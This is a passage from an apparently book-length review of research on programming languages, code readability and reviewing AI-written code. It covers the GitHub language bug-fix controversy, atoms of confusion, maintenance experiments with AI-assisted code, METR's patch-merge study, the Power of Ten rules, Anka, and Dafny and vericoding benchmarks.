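Public repositories also seem to offer a direct comparison of languages, because they record how often developers fixed bugs. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (2014), Ray, Posnett and colleagues analysed 729 projects in 17 languages. They classified a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "error", "bug" or "fix". This gave them 566,000 bug fixes among 1.5 million changes, which they analysed with a regression:

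log(expected bug fixes) = b₀ + b₁ log(changes) + b₂ log(age) + b₃ log(size) + b₄ log(developers) + b(language)

The last term is the language's deviation from the average after adjusting for the other quantities. For C++ it was 0.23. Since exp(0.23) is about 1.26, a C++ project would have about 26% more bug fixes than an otherwise similar project in an average language, or roughly five for every four.

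TypeScript, Clojure, Haskell, Ruby and Scala had significantly fewer bug fixes than average, while C, C++, Objective-C, JavaScript, PHP and Python had significantly more. Ray and colleagues described the effects as modest and warned that they might have other causes, such as the kind of person who prefers a language. Many readers still took the results as proof that functional and statically typed languages prevent bugs.

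Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, obtained the data and found serious errors. The earliest "TypeScript" change dated from 2003, years before the language existed. Many of the files counted as TypeScript were translations of menus and messages into human languages, because those files also have names ending in `.ts`. Only 16 of the 41 supposed TypeScript projects contained any TypeScript. The largest "JavaScript" project was V8, Google's program for running JavaScript, which is mostly written in C++. Its JavaScript files in the data were mainly tests for bugs in the C++ code. The sample also included 18 variants of the Bitcoin software that shared many changes.

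The search for bug fixes was unreliable too. It matched words even inside longer words, so a change that mentioned "infix operators" counted as a fix. Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to check 400 changes. The developers found that 36% of the changes labelled as bug fixes were something else, and that 11% of the others were fixes the search had missed.

Finally, testing many languages at once produces false positives. If 16 languages have no effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Berger and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold. They also simulated the labelling errors 100,000 times to see which results were robust. The table shows how the language terms changed:

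| Language | Original study | After cleaning the data | With labelling errors | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 | yes |
| Objective-C | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 | no |
| C | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 | no |
| PHP | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | no |
| Python | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | no |
| JavaScript | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | no |
| Ruby | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.08 | yes |
| Haskell | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.12 | yes |
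| Scala | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.13 | no |
| Clojure | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.15 | yes |
| TypeScript | −0.43 | removed | removed | no |

C++, Clojure and Haskell survived because they started with large differences that the cleaning hardly changed. Ruby's survival is less convincing because it had failed the stricter threshold before the simulation, and its final value is smaller than that of Scala, which did not survive. The four languages share no obvious property that would explain the result. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) point out in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* that Clojure is dynamically typed, Haskell is statically typed, and Ruby is not a functional language.

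Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that they had always called the effects small, that they had corrected the TypeScript error in a 2017 version, and that the stricter threshold was too conservative. The last point has some merit, because with a common, milder correction and a 5% threshold, the cleaned data still show significant differences for seven languages, including C and Objective-C. But that calculation assumes every label is correct, and more than a third of the supposed bug fixes were something else.

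Any practical difference is small. Berger and colleagues predicted the number of bug fixes for individual projects in C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, and the likely ranges mostly overlapped. Both sides agree there may be no real effect.

Better labels alone would not settle the question, because each project in the GitHub study is a different piece of software. The study therefore compares languages on different tasks, as do comparisons between repository issues in different languages. Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021), in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, reanalysed the original data with a separate baseline for each project. This model predicted bug counts far better than one without project baselines. Its 95% intervals for the language terms included zero for every language except TypeScript, for which the data were faulty. The ranking of languages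 also changed with project size. C++ was the worst or second-worst language at most sizes, but one of the better ones for the largest projects.

### Small patterns that mislead readers

Comparing two versions of the same few lines avoids this problem, since only the way of writing them differs. Suppose a shop uses this C expression to decide whether delivery is free:

```c
free_delivery = member || large_order && !heavy;
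```

`||` means "or", `&&` means "and", and `!` means "not". A reader who groups from left to right will think that heavy orders never qualify. But C evaluates "and" before "or", so a member gets free delivery on any order. Brackets make this visible without changing what the program does:

```c
free_delivery = member || (large_order && !heavy);
```

Researchers call such patterns *atoms of confusion*. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein and colleagues (2017) collected candidates from C programs known to be confusing. In their first experiment, 73 participants worked out the results of short pieces of code and made significantly more mistakes when the patterns were present. A second experiment, with 43 participants, tested longer programs.

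Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the work with 132 computer science students. For seven of the 14 patterns tested, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake than with the plain version of the code. The highest ratios may exaggerate the effect, because when almost nobody misreads the plain version, even a moderate number of mistakes in the other version produces a huge ratio. The other seven patterns had no clear effect, so a pattern that confuses readers of C doesn't necessarily confuse readers of Java.

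An eye-tracking study, *Seeing confusion through a new lens*, measured speed as well. When the researchers clarified the order of operators, as the brackets do above, participants spent 38.6% less time on that part of the code and needed 28% fewer attempts to answer correctly. When they read the confusing version, their eyes jumped back along the line 47.3% more often.

*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) searched 14 well-known C and C++ projects for 15 of these patterns and found one every 23 lines on average. The patterns were also strongly correlated with bug fixes, but this does not prove that they caused the bugs, because difficult code may contain more of both.

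A right answer is an imperfect measure of understanding. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) had programmers talk while they worked through confusing code. Some reached the right answer with faulty reasoning, and others understood the code but made a mistake in the calculation. A reviewer can likewise approve a correct program for the wrong reason, and the misunderstanding may surface only when somebody changes the code.

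Every pattern of this kind has a clearer equivalent in the same language. Teams can ask a model to use the clearer form or have a tool reject the confusing one. A language can also rule out some patterns. C allows `if (x = 0)`, which sets `x` to zero instead of testing whether it is zero, but Rust and Python reject it.

### Indentation and names

Indentation doesn't change what a Java program does, but it can affect reading speed more than most language features in these experiments. In *Indentation in Source Code* (2023), Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues asked 20 participants to work out what short Java programs with nested conditions would print. Participants took 179% more time on average when the code was not indented.

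The reason is probably that indentation lets people skip code:

```java
if (paid) {
    if (inStock) {
        print("ship");
    }
    print("thank you");
}
print("done");
```

If `paid` is false, a reader can skip to the last line, because it is the next one at the left margin. Without indentation, the reader has to match the brackets first. This illustrates Dijkstra's argument on a small scale, since the layout shows which parts of the program run.

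The size of indentation's effect depends on the task. Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues, in *Indentation: Simply a Matter of Style or Support for Program Comprehension?* (2019), compared different depths of indentation with 22 participants and found no significant effect. Indentation can help readers skip code, but they have little to skip when they must follow every line. Indentation is also a weak reason to prefer one language to another, because Python requires it and free tools add it automatically in Java, Rust and most other languages.

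Names are harder to fix automatically because choosing a good one requires knowing what the code is for. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to look for defects in short pieces of code. The developers were 19% faster when the names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. This is one of the few experiments that tested people on finding defects, but the developers knew there was something to find, and reviewers usually don't.

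Good names help models too, as Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment with meaningless names showed. Neither result is much evidence about misleading names, which could be worse than meaningless ones. If a function called `subtractDiscount` adds the discount, its name gives a hurried reviewer a reason not to check the sign.

### Complexity metrics

If a formula could predict how hard code is to understand, a tool could flag the parts of an agent's work that need the most careful review. The best-known candidate is cyclomatic complexity, which in its basic form is the number of decisions in a function plus one. The loop that adds up prices has one decision, so its complexity is 2. A function that returns the name of a month by checking for each of the twelve numbers has a complexity of 13, but most people would find it easy. The delivery expression is easy to misread, but it adds nothing to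 the basic count because it contains no branching statement.

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2021), tested 121 metrics of code, documentation and developer experience against 444 evaluations from 63 developers. No single metric captured how well the developers understood the code.

A newer metric, cognitive complexity, gives extra weight to nested conditions and loops. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier experiments. People took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it as harder, but the results for the correctness of their answers were mixed. A team can therefore use a high score to anticipate a slow review, but it can't assume that a reviewer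 will correctly understand code with a low score.

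## Reviewing and maintaining code written by models

In most of those experiments, people read code written by other people. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer inherits code written with an AI assistant. Their experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

### One developer takes over from another

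All participants worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application with about 2,000 lines of code in 47 files. By design, it had mediocre code and a bug. In the first phase, participants added a filter for total recipe time. This produced 76 working solutions, 39 from people who used an AI assistant and 37 from people who didn't. In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions, written by a developer they did not know, and added a filter for cost per serving. They had to work without AI.

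The researchers randomly assigned the second developers to solutions, but they gave AI assistants to first developers who already liked using them. This group included more Java beginners than the group without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups of second developers comparable, but the code they inherited may differ for reasons other than AI.

These are the results after the second phase:

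| Measure | Inherited code written with AI | Inherited code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Lines of code that the tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeHealth is a score that falls when a program contains patterns that make it hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that sells CodeHealth.

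None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 37-minute gap runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The two groups' times overlapped almost completely. If you picked one developer from each group at random, the one with the AI-assisted code would have finished first only about 54% of the time.

Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely size of an effect (the prior) and updates it with the data. They estimated that inheriting code from a habitual AI user reduced the time by 13%, with a 95% interval from a 46% reduction to a 33% increase. The probability that such code saved any time was 76% with a neutral prior and below 40% with a pessimistic one. The data have not settled the question, because the answer depends so much on the prior.

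The analysis did find a small benefit for CodeHealth. Code first written by a habitual AI user ended up 0.10 points higher (interval 0.02 to 0.19), and this held for all the priors. The first developer's skill in Java mattered more, with code from advanced developers ending up 0.16 points higher than code from beginners.

In the first phase, the median time was 31% shorter with AI. Developers in that phase therefore seem to have saved time without leaving an obvious burden for those in the second. But the experiment could have missed a moderate burden, because the second phase had 75 people and the researchers wanted at least 128. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

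The times were also very noisy. Nearly half of the participants took breaks, and many of them later estimated their working time to the nearest half hour. Some restructured large parts of the program, while one said the actual code changes had probably taken less than five minutes.

Two thirds of the people assigned to the second phase never submitted a working solution. If AI-assisted code had made more of them give up, the times of those who finished would not show it. This probably didn't happen, because the researchers invited about three people for each first-phase solution, so roughly a third finished in both groups.

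### What a small Java task leaves open

The experiment used only Java, so it cannot show whether AI-assisted code is harder to take over in some languages than in others. Java's compiler checked the types for both groups, which may have removed some differences that would have appeared in Python.

The two kinds of code did tend to deteriorate in different ways. Of the developers who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated method worse, compared with 31% of the others. They also introduced long conditions more often (18% compared with 3%), usually by adding the new filter to an existing check for missing values. In simplified form:

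```java
if (query == null && maxTime == null) { ... }                     // inherited
if (query == null && maxTime == null && maxCost == null) { ... }  // extended
```

This is the quickest way to add a filter, but the condition grows with every new one.

Developers more often introduced methods that pass around many plain numbers and pieces of text when they inherited code written without AI (26%) than with it (8%). In such methods, Java's type checker won't catch a swapped time and cost if both are whole numbers. Some of these percentages are based on very few people; only eight participants in total introduced a long condition, for example.

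The average CodeHealth score also does not reflect how much code there is to read. The median AI user added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median participant without AI, but four AI users added more than 2,000 each. The largest submission had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase, with 10,788 new lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a library for styling web pages.

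Borg and colleagues consider this kind of bloat a greater danger than badly written files. They cite a study by He and colleagues (2026) of 806 GitHub projects. After adopting Cursor, an AI code editor, the projects added code much faster, but the code became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checkers.

The experiment's biggest limitation is probably the age of the tools. Most AI users worked with late-2024 versions of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. People who accept suggestions a few lines at a time usually read them, while someone who delegates the task to a current agent may get better code but know much less about it. The experiment did not test that kind of delegation, or maintenance with an agent, which the next developer would now probably use too.

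### Approving code without understanding it

The second developers had to change the program, which tested whether they understood it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that reviewers face no such test. Programmers who misunderstand unfamiliar code usually fail when they try to change it, but reviewers can misunderstand an AI-written change that has passed its tests and still approve it, with nothing to correct them.

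Reviewers therefore have to judge their own understanding, and people are often bad at this. Spinellis cites an experiment in which students who were asked to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers turned out to understand them much less well than they had thought. They overestimated their understanding of how things work more than their knowledge of plain facts, and a reviewer mostly needs to know how things work. Writing down what a change should do with a particular input, before running it, would be an easy way for reviewers to check whether they have understood it.

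Spinellis also argues that faults in model-written code are unusually hard to see, because a model chooses probable tokens and so its wrong code tends to look right. This is too strong a claim about all model-written code, since the models in earlier experiments often forgot imports or mixed up types. It is more convincing for a coding agent's finished work, because the compiler and tests have already exposed the obvious mistakes. But a human programmer's finished work has been through the same checks, and Spinellis offers no measurements to show that the model's remaining faults are harder to find.

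Another difficulty is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. Suppose an agent adds discount codes to a shop's website. It writes a new function for rounding prices, although the shop already has one, and leaves out the expiry date the codes should have. A reviewer who accepts the duplicate function makes an error of commission, which means going along with something wrong. Overlooking the missing expiry date is an error of omission, which is easier to make because there is no wrong line to spot.

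The programming language can help catch some omissions. Rust's compiler can require the programmer to handle an expired discount code, just as it requires them to handle a missing price, but only if somebody thought of expiry when defining the type. An automatic check is also as thorough on the hundredth change as on the first, while a human reviewer may become less careful.

The evidence for automation bias comes from other fields where people work with automated advice. Spinellis makes a reasonable case that the bias also affects code review but cites no experiment with reviewers of AI-written code, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

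### A 13,000-line change to OCaml

Reviewers often ask an author why the code works as it does, and this is difficult to answer when a model made the decisions. OCaml's developers faced this problem in late 2025, when Joel Reymont submitted more than 13,000 lines of AI-written code for the compiler. The change added debugging information in a standard format called DWARF, which lets a programmer pause a compiled program and inspect its variables.

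Reymont described the work in a forum thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the code, OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, and Claude addressed the comments. Codex wrote roughly the last 10%, when Claude kept getting stuck. All the tests passed. Reymont steered the models for several days without writing any code, but said he could follow and explain the result.

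Some of the files named Mark Shinwell as an author, although he had not written them. Shinwell works on OxCaml, the trading firm Jane Street's version of OCaml, and OxCaml already had this feature. When someone asked about the attribution, Reymont replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in stein, 2025).

Someone in the forum thread called the change largely a copy of OxCaml's work and pointed out that both lacked the same features. Reymont had an AI compare the two, and it reported substantial differences. The shared gaps are a reason to suspect copying, but neither they nor an AI's opinion of AI-written code can settle whether it happened.

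According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, the maintainer Gabriel Scherer turned the change down because its copyright was unclear, nobody had discussed the design beforehand, and OxCaml's developers were already working on the same feature. The project also had too few people to review so much code and maintain it for years. If a reviewer could check 200 lines an hour, reading all 13,000 lines once would take 65 hours.

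None of these objections concerned a type error. OCaml has one of the stricter type checkers in common use. It could confirm that the parts of the change fitted together, but the maintainers could not use it to determine where the code came from, whether they wanted this design or who would repair it later.

Reymont's position also has some force. He wanted a debugger that worked on his Mac, and now he had one. He found that projects expect a long discussion before anybody writes code, whereas he could get a working version from an AI with very little. One reply he quotes from the maintainers' side partly blames OCaml's lack of a clear policy on AI-assisted work. But another reply says that the difficulty was finding an approach with "a reasonable maintenance burden", rather than producing a working version.

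OCaml's shortage of reviewers predates AI-written code. According to *Maintenance bottlenecks in the compiler distribution*, another thread on the forum, maintainers have complained since 2014 that more people want to submit changes than review them. The project does accept some AI-written code. A participant in a 2026 thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, describes its policy as lenient and based on merit, and mentions a core maintainer who sometimes uses models for work on tests.

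ezyang (2026) advises maintainers to let agents fix routine test failures and do the mechanical parts of a review, so that human attention is the only thing in short supply. Where a change still needs too much work, the maintainer should hand some of it back to the contributor. For a change like Reymont's, this could mean agreeing on a design first and then submitting it in pieces small enough to review. It would take away much of the speed that made the AI attractive to him.

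### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how often maintainers reject AI-written code, using much smaller changes than the rejected one discussed above. Four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

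The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches people had written. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, which suggests that review is quite subjective or that standards had changed since the patches were merged.

METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

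The published averages suggest a slightly lower figure. They imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the passing patches. Dividing by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches, gives an adjusted acceptance rate of between 55% and 60%, or a rejection rate of a little over 40%. This adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rejection rate for AI patches anywhere from roughly 30% to 50%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

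The maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection:

| Reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not properly fix the issue, or it has bugs |
| Breaks other code | The patch causes a fault elsewhere in the project |
| Code quality | The patch is too long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's standards |

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had fewer failed tests and more patches whose only fault was quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

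A type checker could catch some of the patches that break other code, but not those that fix the wrong problem or duplicate a function the project already has. Since all three projects are in Python, METR's results don't show whether maintainers of Java or Rust projects would reject fewer patches.

The comparison between people and models favored people in one respect, because their patches had already been through review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The comparison also favored the models, because the maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, though a real project might have required them. The human-written fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the study provides little evidence about changes the size of Reymont's.

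METR also found signs that the rate at which maintainers would accept models' code was rising more slowly than the rate at which it passed tests, by about ten percentage points a year. This evidence is weak because the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, shrinks to about four points a year when the analysis includes only the best models of their time, and reverses for scikit-learn.

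### No direct test of language and review

There appears to be no published experiment that varies the language or structure of model-written code and measures how many defects people find in it. Similar studies either don't have people review the code or don't compare languages or structures.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) used automatic checkers rather than human reviewers to assess more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java code written by developers and by three models. The models had about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the developers in Python, but 22,000 more in Java. The researchers used a different checker for each language, Pylint for Python and PMD for Java, which weakens these results as an argument against using models to write Java.

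Warnings from a static checker such as PMD are often not bugs. Borg, Hewett and colleagues ran PMD with every rule switched on and got 450 warnings for RecipeFinder before any participant had edited it, 113 of them about missing comments. If models and people have different habits in things like commenting, their scores can differ a lot even when their programs work equally well.

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) also relied on automatic analysis. It found fewer bugs in the models' code than in human code, and they often took less effort to fix. On the hardest problems, however, the models sometimes introduced serious structural faults that the human solutions did not have. Short, easy programs may therefore be a poor basis for judging maintainability.

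Researchers could run a direct test by giving reviewers the same program in Python, Java and Rust, with the same hidden fault, such as a discount that applies twice. Some of the programs should have no fault, and the reviewers should not know which. Otherwise, a reviewer who reported faults everywhere would get a perfect score. The researchers would count the faults found, the false alarms and the time taken.

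Such an experiment would measure only how well people read each language. A fair comparison also has to include the faults that one language's compiler catches and another's lets through. Researchers could have an agent write the same program in each language until it passes the tests, and then give reviewers the code with whatever faults remain.

Either version would need many participants. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the faults in one language and 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 385 independent reviews in each language. That is five times the number of people who finished the second phase of the RecipeFinder experiment. Having each person review several programs would reduce the number of people needed, but not the total amount of reviewing.

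### Well-structured code and later AI edits

The next person to change a program will probably ask a model to do it, so code quality would matter less if it helped only human readers. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also helps models, using 5,000 Python solutions to contest problems, each with 60 to 120 lines of code. Half had a CodeHealth score of about 9 or more, which counts as healthy, and half had a lower score.

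The researchers asked six models to refactor the programs, which means improving their structure without changing what they do. Five were medium-sized open-weight models, and the sixth was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also tested Claude Code. Each program had passed its tests before the change, so if a test failed afterwards, the model had broken something.

Models were 15% to 30% less likely to break healthy programs than unhealthy ones. For instance, a model that breaks 20 out of 100 unhealthy programs would break 14 to 17 out of 100 healthy ones. CodeHealth also predicted failures better than program length or perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the code.

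This doesn't prove that tidying a program makes it safer for a model to edit. Programs with low scores may solve harder problems, which would make them easier to break even if they were tidy. A model also has more to clean up in them, and each extra change could introduce a mistake. The restriction on length only partly addresses these problems. A stronger experiment would ask a model to make the same small change to a tidy and an untidy version of the same program.

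The models' work was also harder than usual because the researchers removed the comments from the programs and did not let Claude Code run commands, so it could not test its changes. An agent that can run tests would probably notice and repair many of the broken programs. For code without good tests, a low score is still a sensible reason to check an AI's changes more carefully. Like the RecipeFinder experiment, this one used a measure that CodeScene sells, and both Borg and Tornhill work there.

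## Restricted languages and machine-checked proofs

Tidy code is easier to review, but a reviewer still has to check all of it. Stricter limits on what a program may contain can allow a tool to check some properties for every possible input, so the reviewer does not have to.

### Ten rules for safety-critical C

In 2006, Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed the Power of Ten, a set of ten rules for C programs that people's lives may depend on. Most coding guidelines at the time contained well over 100 rules and had little effect on what developers did. Holzmann wanted rules few enough to remember and precise enough for a tool to check.

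One rule requires a fixed upper limit on every loop. This code adds up the prices in a linked list, in which each item points to the next:

```c
while (item != NULL) {
    total = total + item->price;
    item = item->next;
}
```

If a fault elsewhere makes the last item point back to the first, the loop never ends. To rule this out, a reviewer has to read all the code that changes the list. The restricted version has a limit:

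```c
for (i = 0; i < MAX_ITEMS && item != NULL; i = i + 1) {
    total = total + item->price;
    item = item->next;
}
if (item != NULL) return ERROR;
```

A tool can now confirm that the loop makes at most `MAX_ITEMS` passes for any list. If the limit is 1,000 and each pass takes at most two microseconds, the loop takes at most two milliseconds. The reviewer no longer needs to check that the loop ends, and can instead check whether 1,000 passes are enough and whether the caller handles the error properly.

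Another rule bans recursion and the `goto` that Dijkstra argued against. Every unfinished function call takes up some memory on the program's stack. Suppose `main` needs 200 bytes and calls `read_order`, which needs 120 and calls `find_price`, which needs 80. Without recursion, a tool can follow every chain of calls, add up the bytes, and show that this program never uses more than 400. If `find_price` could call itself, the total might depend on the input. A further rule bans function pointers, which let a program choose which function to call while it runs. One reason is that they can prevent a tool from proving that there is no recursion.

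Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The Power of Ten avoids this problem by rejecting every loop without an obvious limit, including loops that would stop. Holzmann reported encouraging results from trials at the laboratory but no controlled comparison. The extra writing the rules require should matter less when a model does it, and since the result is still ordinary C, the model can use what it learned from existing C code.

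### A small language made for models

A new language gives up that advantage. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, designed one anyway, on the theory that models make mistakes because ordinary languages offer too many ways to do the same thing. Anka is a language for processing tables of data. Each of its 18 data operations has only one form, and the programmer has to name every result:

```
STEP keep_big:
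    FILTER sales WHERE price > 500 INTO big_sales
STEP add_up:
    AGGREGATE big_sales COMPUTE SUM(price) AS revenue INTO result
```

Python programmers usually do this with the pandas library and often reuse a name such as `df`:

```python
df = df[df.price > 500]
revenue = df.price.sum()
count = len(df)
```

If `count` should be the number of all sales, this code is wrong, because `df` now contains only the big ones. An Anka program has to name either `sales` or `big_sales`, so a reviewer can see which table it counts. According to Al Mazrouei, reused names caused 42% of the errors in the failed Python programs.

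Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, wrote ten programs per task in each language. A task counted as solved if at least half of them gave the right output. These are the shares of tasks solved, in percent:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Anka | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five steps in sequence | 10 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Finance | 20 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| Filtering | 10 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Complex logic | 10 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
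| Totals, new columns and text | 30 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Overall | 80 | 95.8 | 91.2 |

GPT-4o-mini, which Al Mazrouei tested only on the tasks with several steps, scored 86.7% in Anka and 60% in Python.

Anka's lead comes entirely from those ten tasks. On the other 70, Python was slightly ahead, 95.7% to 95.2%. Haiku failed four of the ten tasks in Python and none in Anka. If the languages were equally good, four such differences would all favour the same language one time in eight, so Anka's lead could easily be chance.

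Al Mazrouei describes a benchmark of 100 tasks, but the published results leave out 20 "adversarial" tasks meant to trigger common errors, and the overall scores match the average of the other 80. The results also include scores of 96.7% and 86.7% for categories of ten tasks, where the share solved should be a multiple of 10%.

The prompts also differed. The Anka prompt included a guide of about 100 lines, while the Python prompt relied on the model's existing knowledge of pandas. Anka needs a guide because the language is new to every model, but a guide with examples also shows the model how to split a task into named steps. A Python guide of the same length could include an instruction to give every intermediate result a new name. If reused names are the main problem, this might remove much of Anka's advantage without a new language. Both models scored 60% in Python, which Al Mazrouei attributes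 to systematic difficulty, but four badly described tasks would have the same effect.

Despite the lack of training code, 99.9% of Haiku's Anka programs had valid syntax. But Anka is small enough to explain in a prompt, unlike a general-purpose language with its libraries. Agents often struggled with unfamiliar general-purpose languages even when they had a compiler.

Anka also allows `WHILE` loops and has a command that sends data to a web address, so a reviewer can't assume that every Anka program ends or keeps its data private. Al Mazrouei did not test whether people find Anka programs easier to check.

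### A specification for the largest element

Neither banning recursion nor naming every result can establish that a program gives the right answer. For that, somebody has to write a specification. Dafny, a language for verified programs, puts it in the same file as the code. Here is a function that returns the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
    requires a.Length > 0
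    ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
    ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
{
    m := a[0];
    var k := 1;
    while k < a.Length
        invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
        invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
        invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
    {
        if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
        k := k + 1;
    }
}
```

The specification consists of the `requires` and `ensures` lines. The caller must supply a non-empty list. When the function returns, no element may be larger than the result `m`, and `m` must be in the list.

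The `invariant` lines are part of the proof and state that `m` is the largest of the first `k` elements whenever the loop starts a new pass. Dafny checks them much as a reader could check the loop that added up prices, but it uses a solver, a program that searches for a case in which a condition fails. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so the invariants cover the whole list and match the two `ensures` lines. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that people often still have to supply such invariants, which requires knowledge that most developers don't have. A model can now write many of them.

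A reviewer can skip the loop and read only the first four lines, but any mistake in those lines defeats the purpose. For the list 3, 7, 5, these are three possible results:

| Program | Result | No element is larger | Result is in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the largest element | 7 | yes | yes |
| Returns the largest element plus one | 8 | yes | no |
| Returns the first element | 3 | no | yes |

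If someone writing the specification forgets the second `ensures` line, Dafny can accept a program that returns 8 for the list 3, 7, 5. Without the first line, it can accept one that returns 3. Both proofs are valid, but an ordinary test with this list would reveal either mistake, so tests remain useful for checking the specification.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. If the `requires` line contradicts itself, for example by requiring a list to be both empty and not empty, Dafny accepts any program, because no valid call exists. If the function were allowed to change the list, it could fill it with zeros and return zero, which would satisfy both `ensures` lines. Dafny prevents this by letting a function change an existing list only if its specification has a `modifies` line.

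### Vericoding in Dafny, Verus and Lean

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects a hallucinated proof and the model has to try again.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task they call vericoding. They used Dafny, Lean and Verus, which is a tool for verifying Rust programs. Dafny and Verus rely mainly on automatic solvers. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the author builds the proof step by step.

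Nine models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The table gives the share of tasks that at least one model solved, in percent, for some of the sources:

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen | 95.9 | 77.9 | 44.2 |
| Verina | 87.3 | 46.8 | 25.4 |
| APPS | 83.0 | 38.8 | 38.5 |
| NumPy, simple | 75.9 | 37.9 | 52.5 |
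| NumPy, with a new Lean feature | 77.9 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
| Arithmetic with very large numbers | 48.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| All tasks | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |
| All tasks, best single model | 67.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |

No single model achieved the often-quoted success rates of 82%, 44% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, and GPT-5 did best in the other two languages.

Dafny led on every source, but Lean did better than Verus on two of the sources in the table and about equally well on APPS. Much of Verus's overall lead over Lean comes from the second set of NumPy tasks, which makes up a quarter of the Lean total and uses a feature too new to appear much in the models' training data. Without this set, the overall rates are 40% for Verus and 33% for Lean, a gap of seven points instead of 17.

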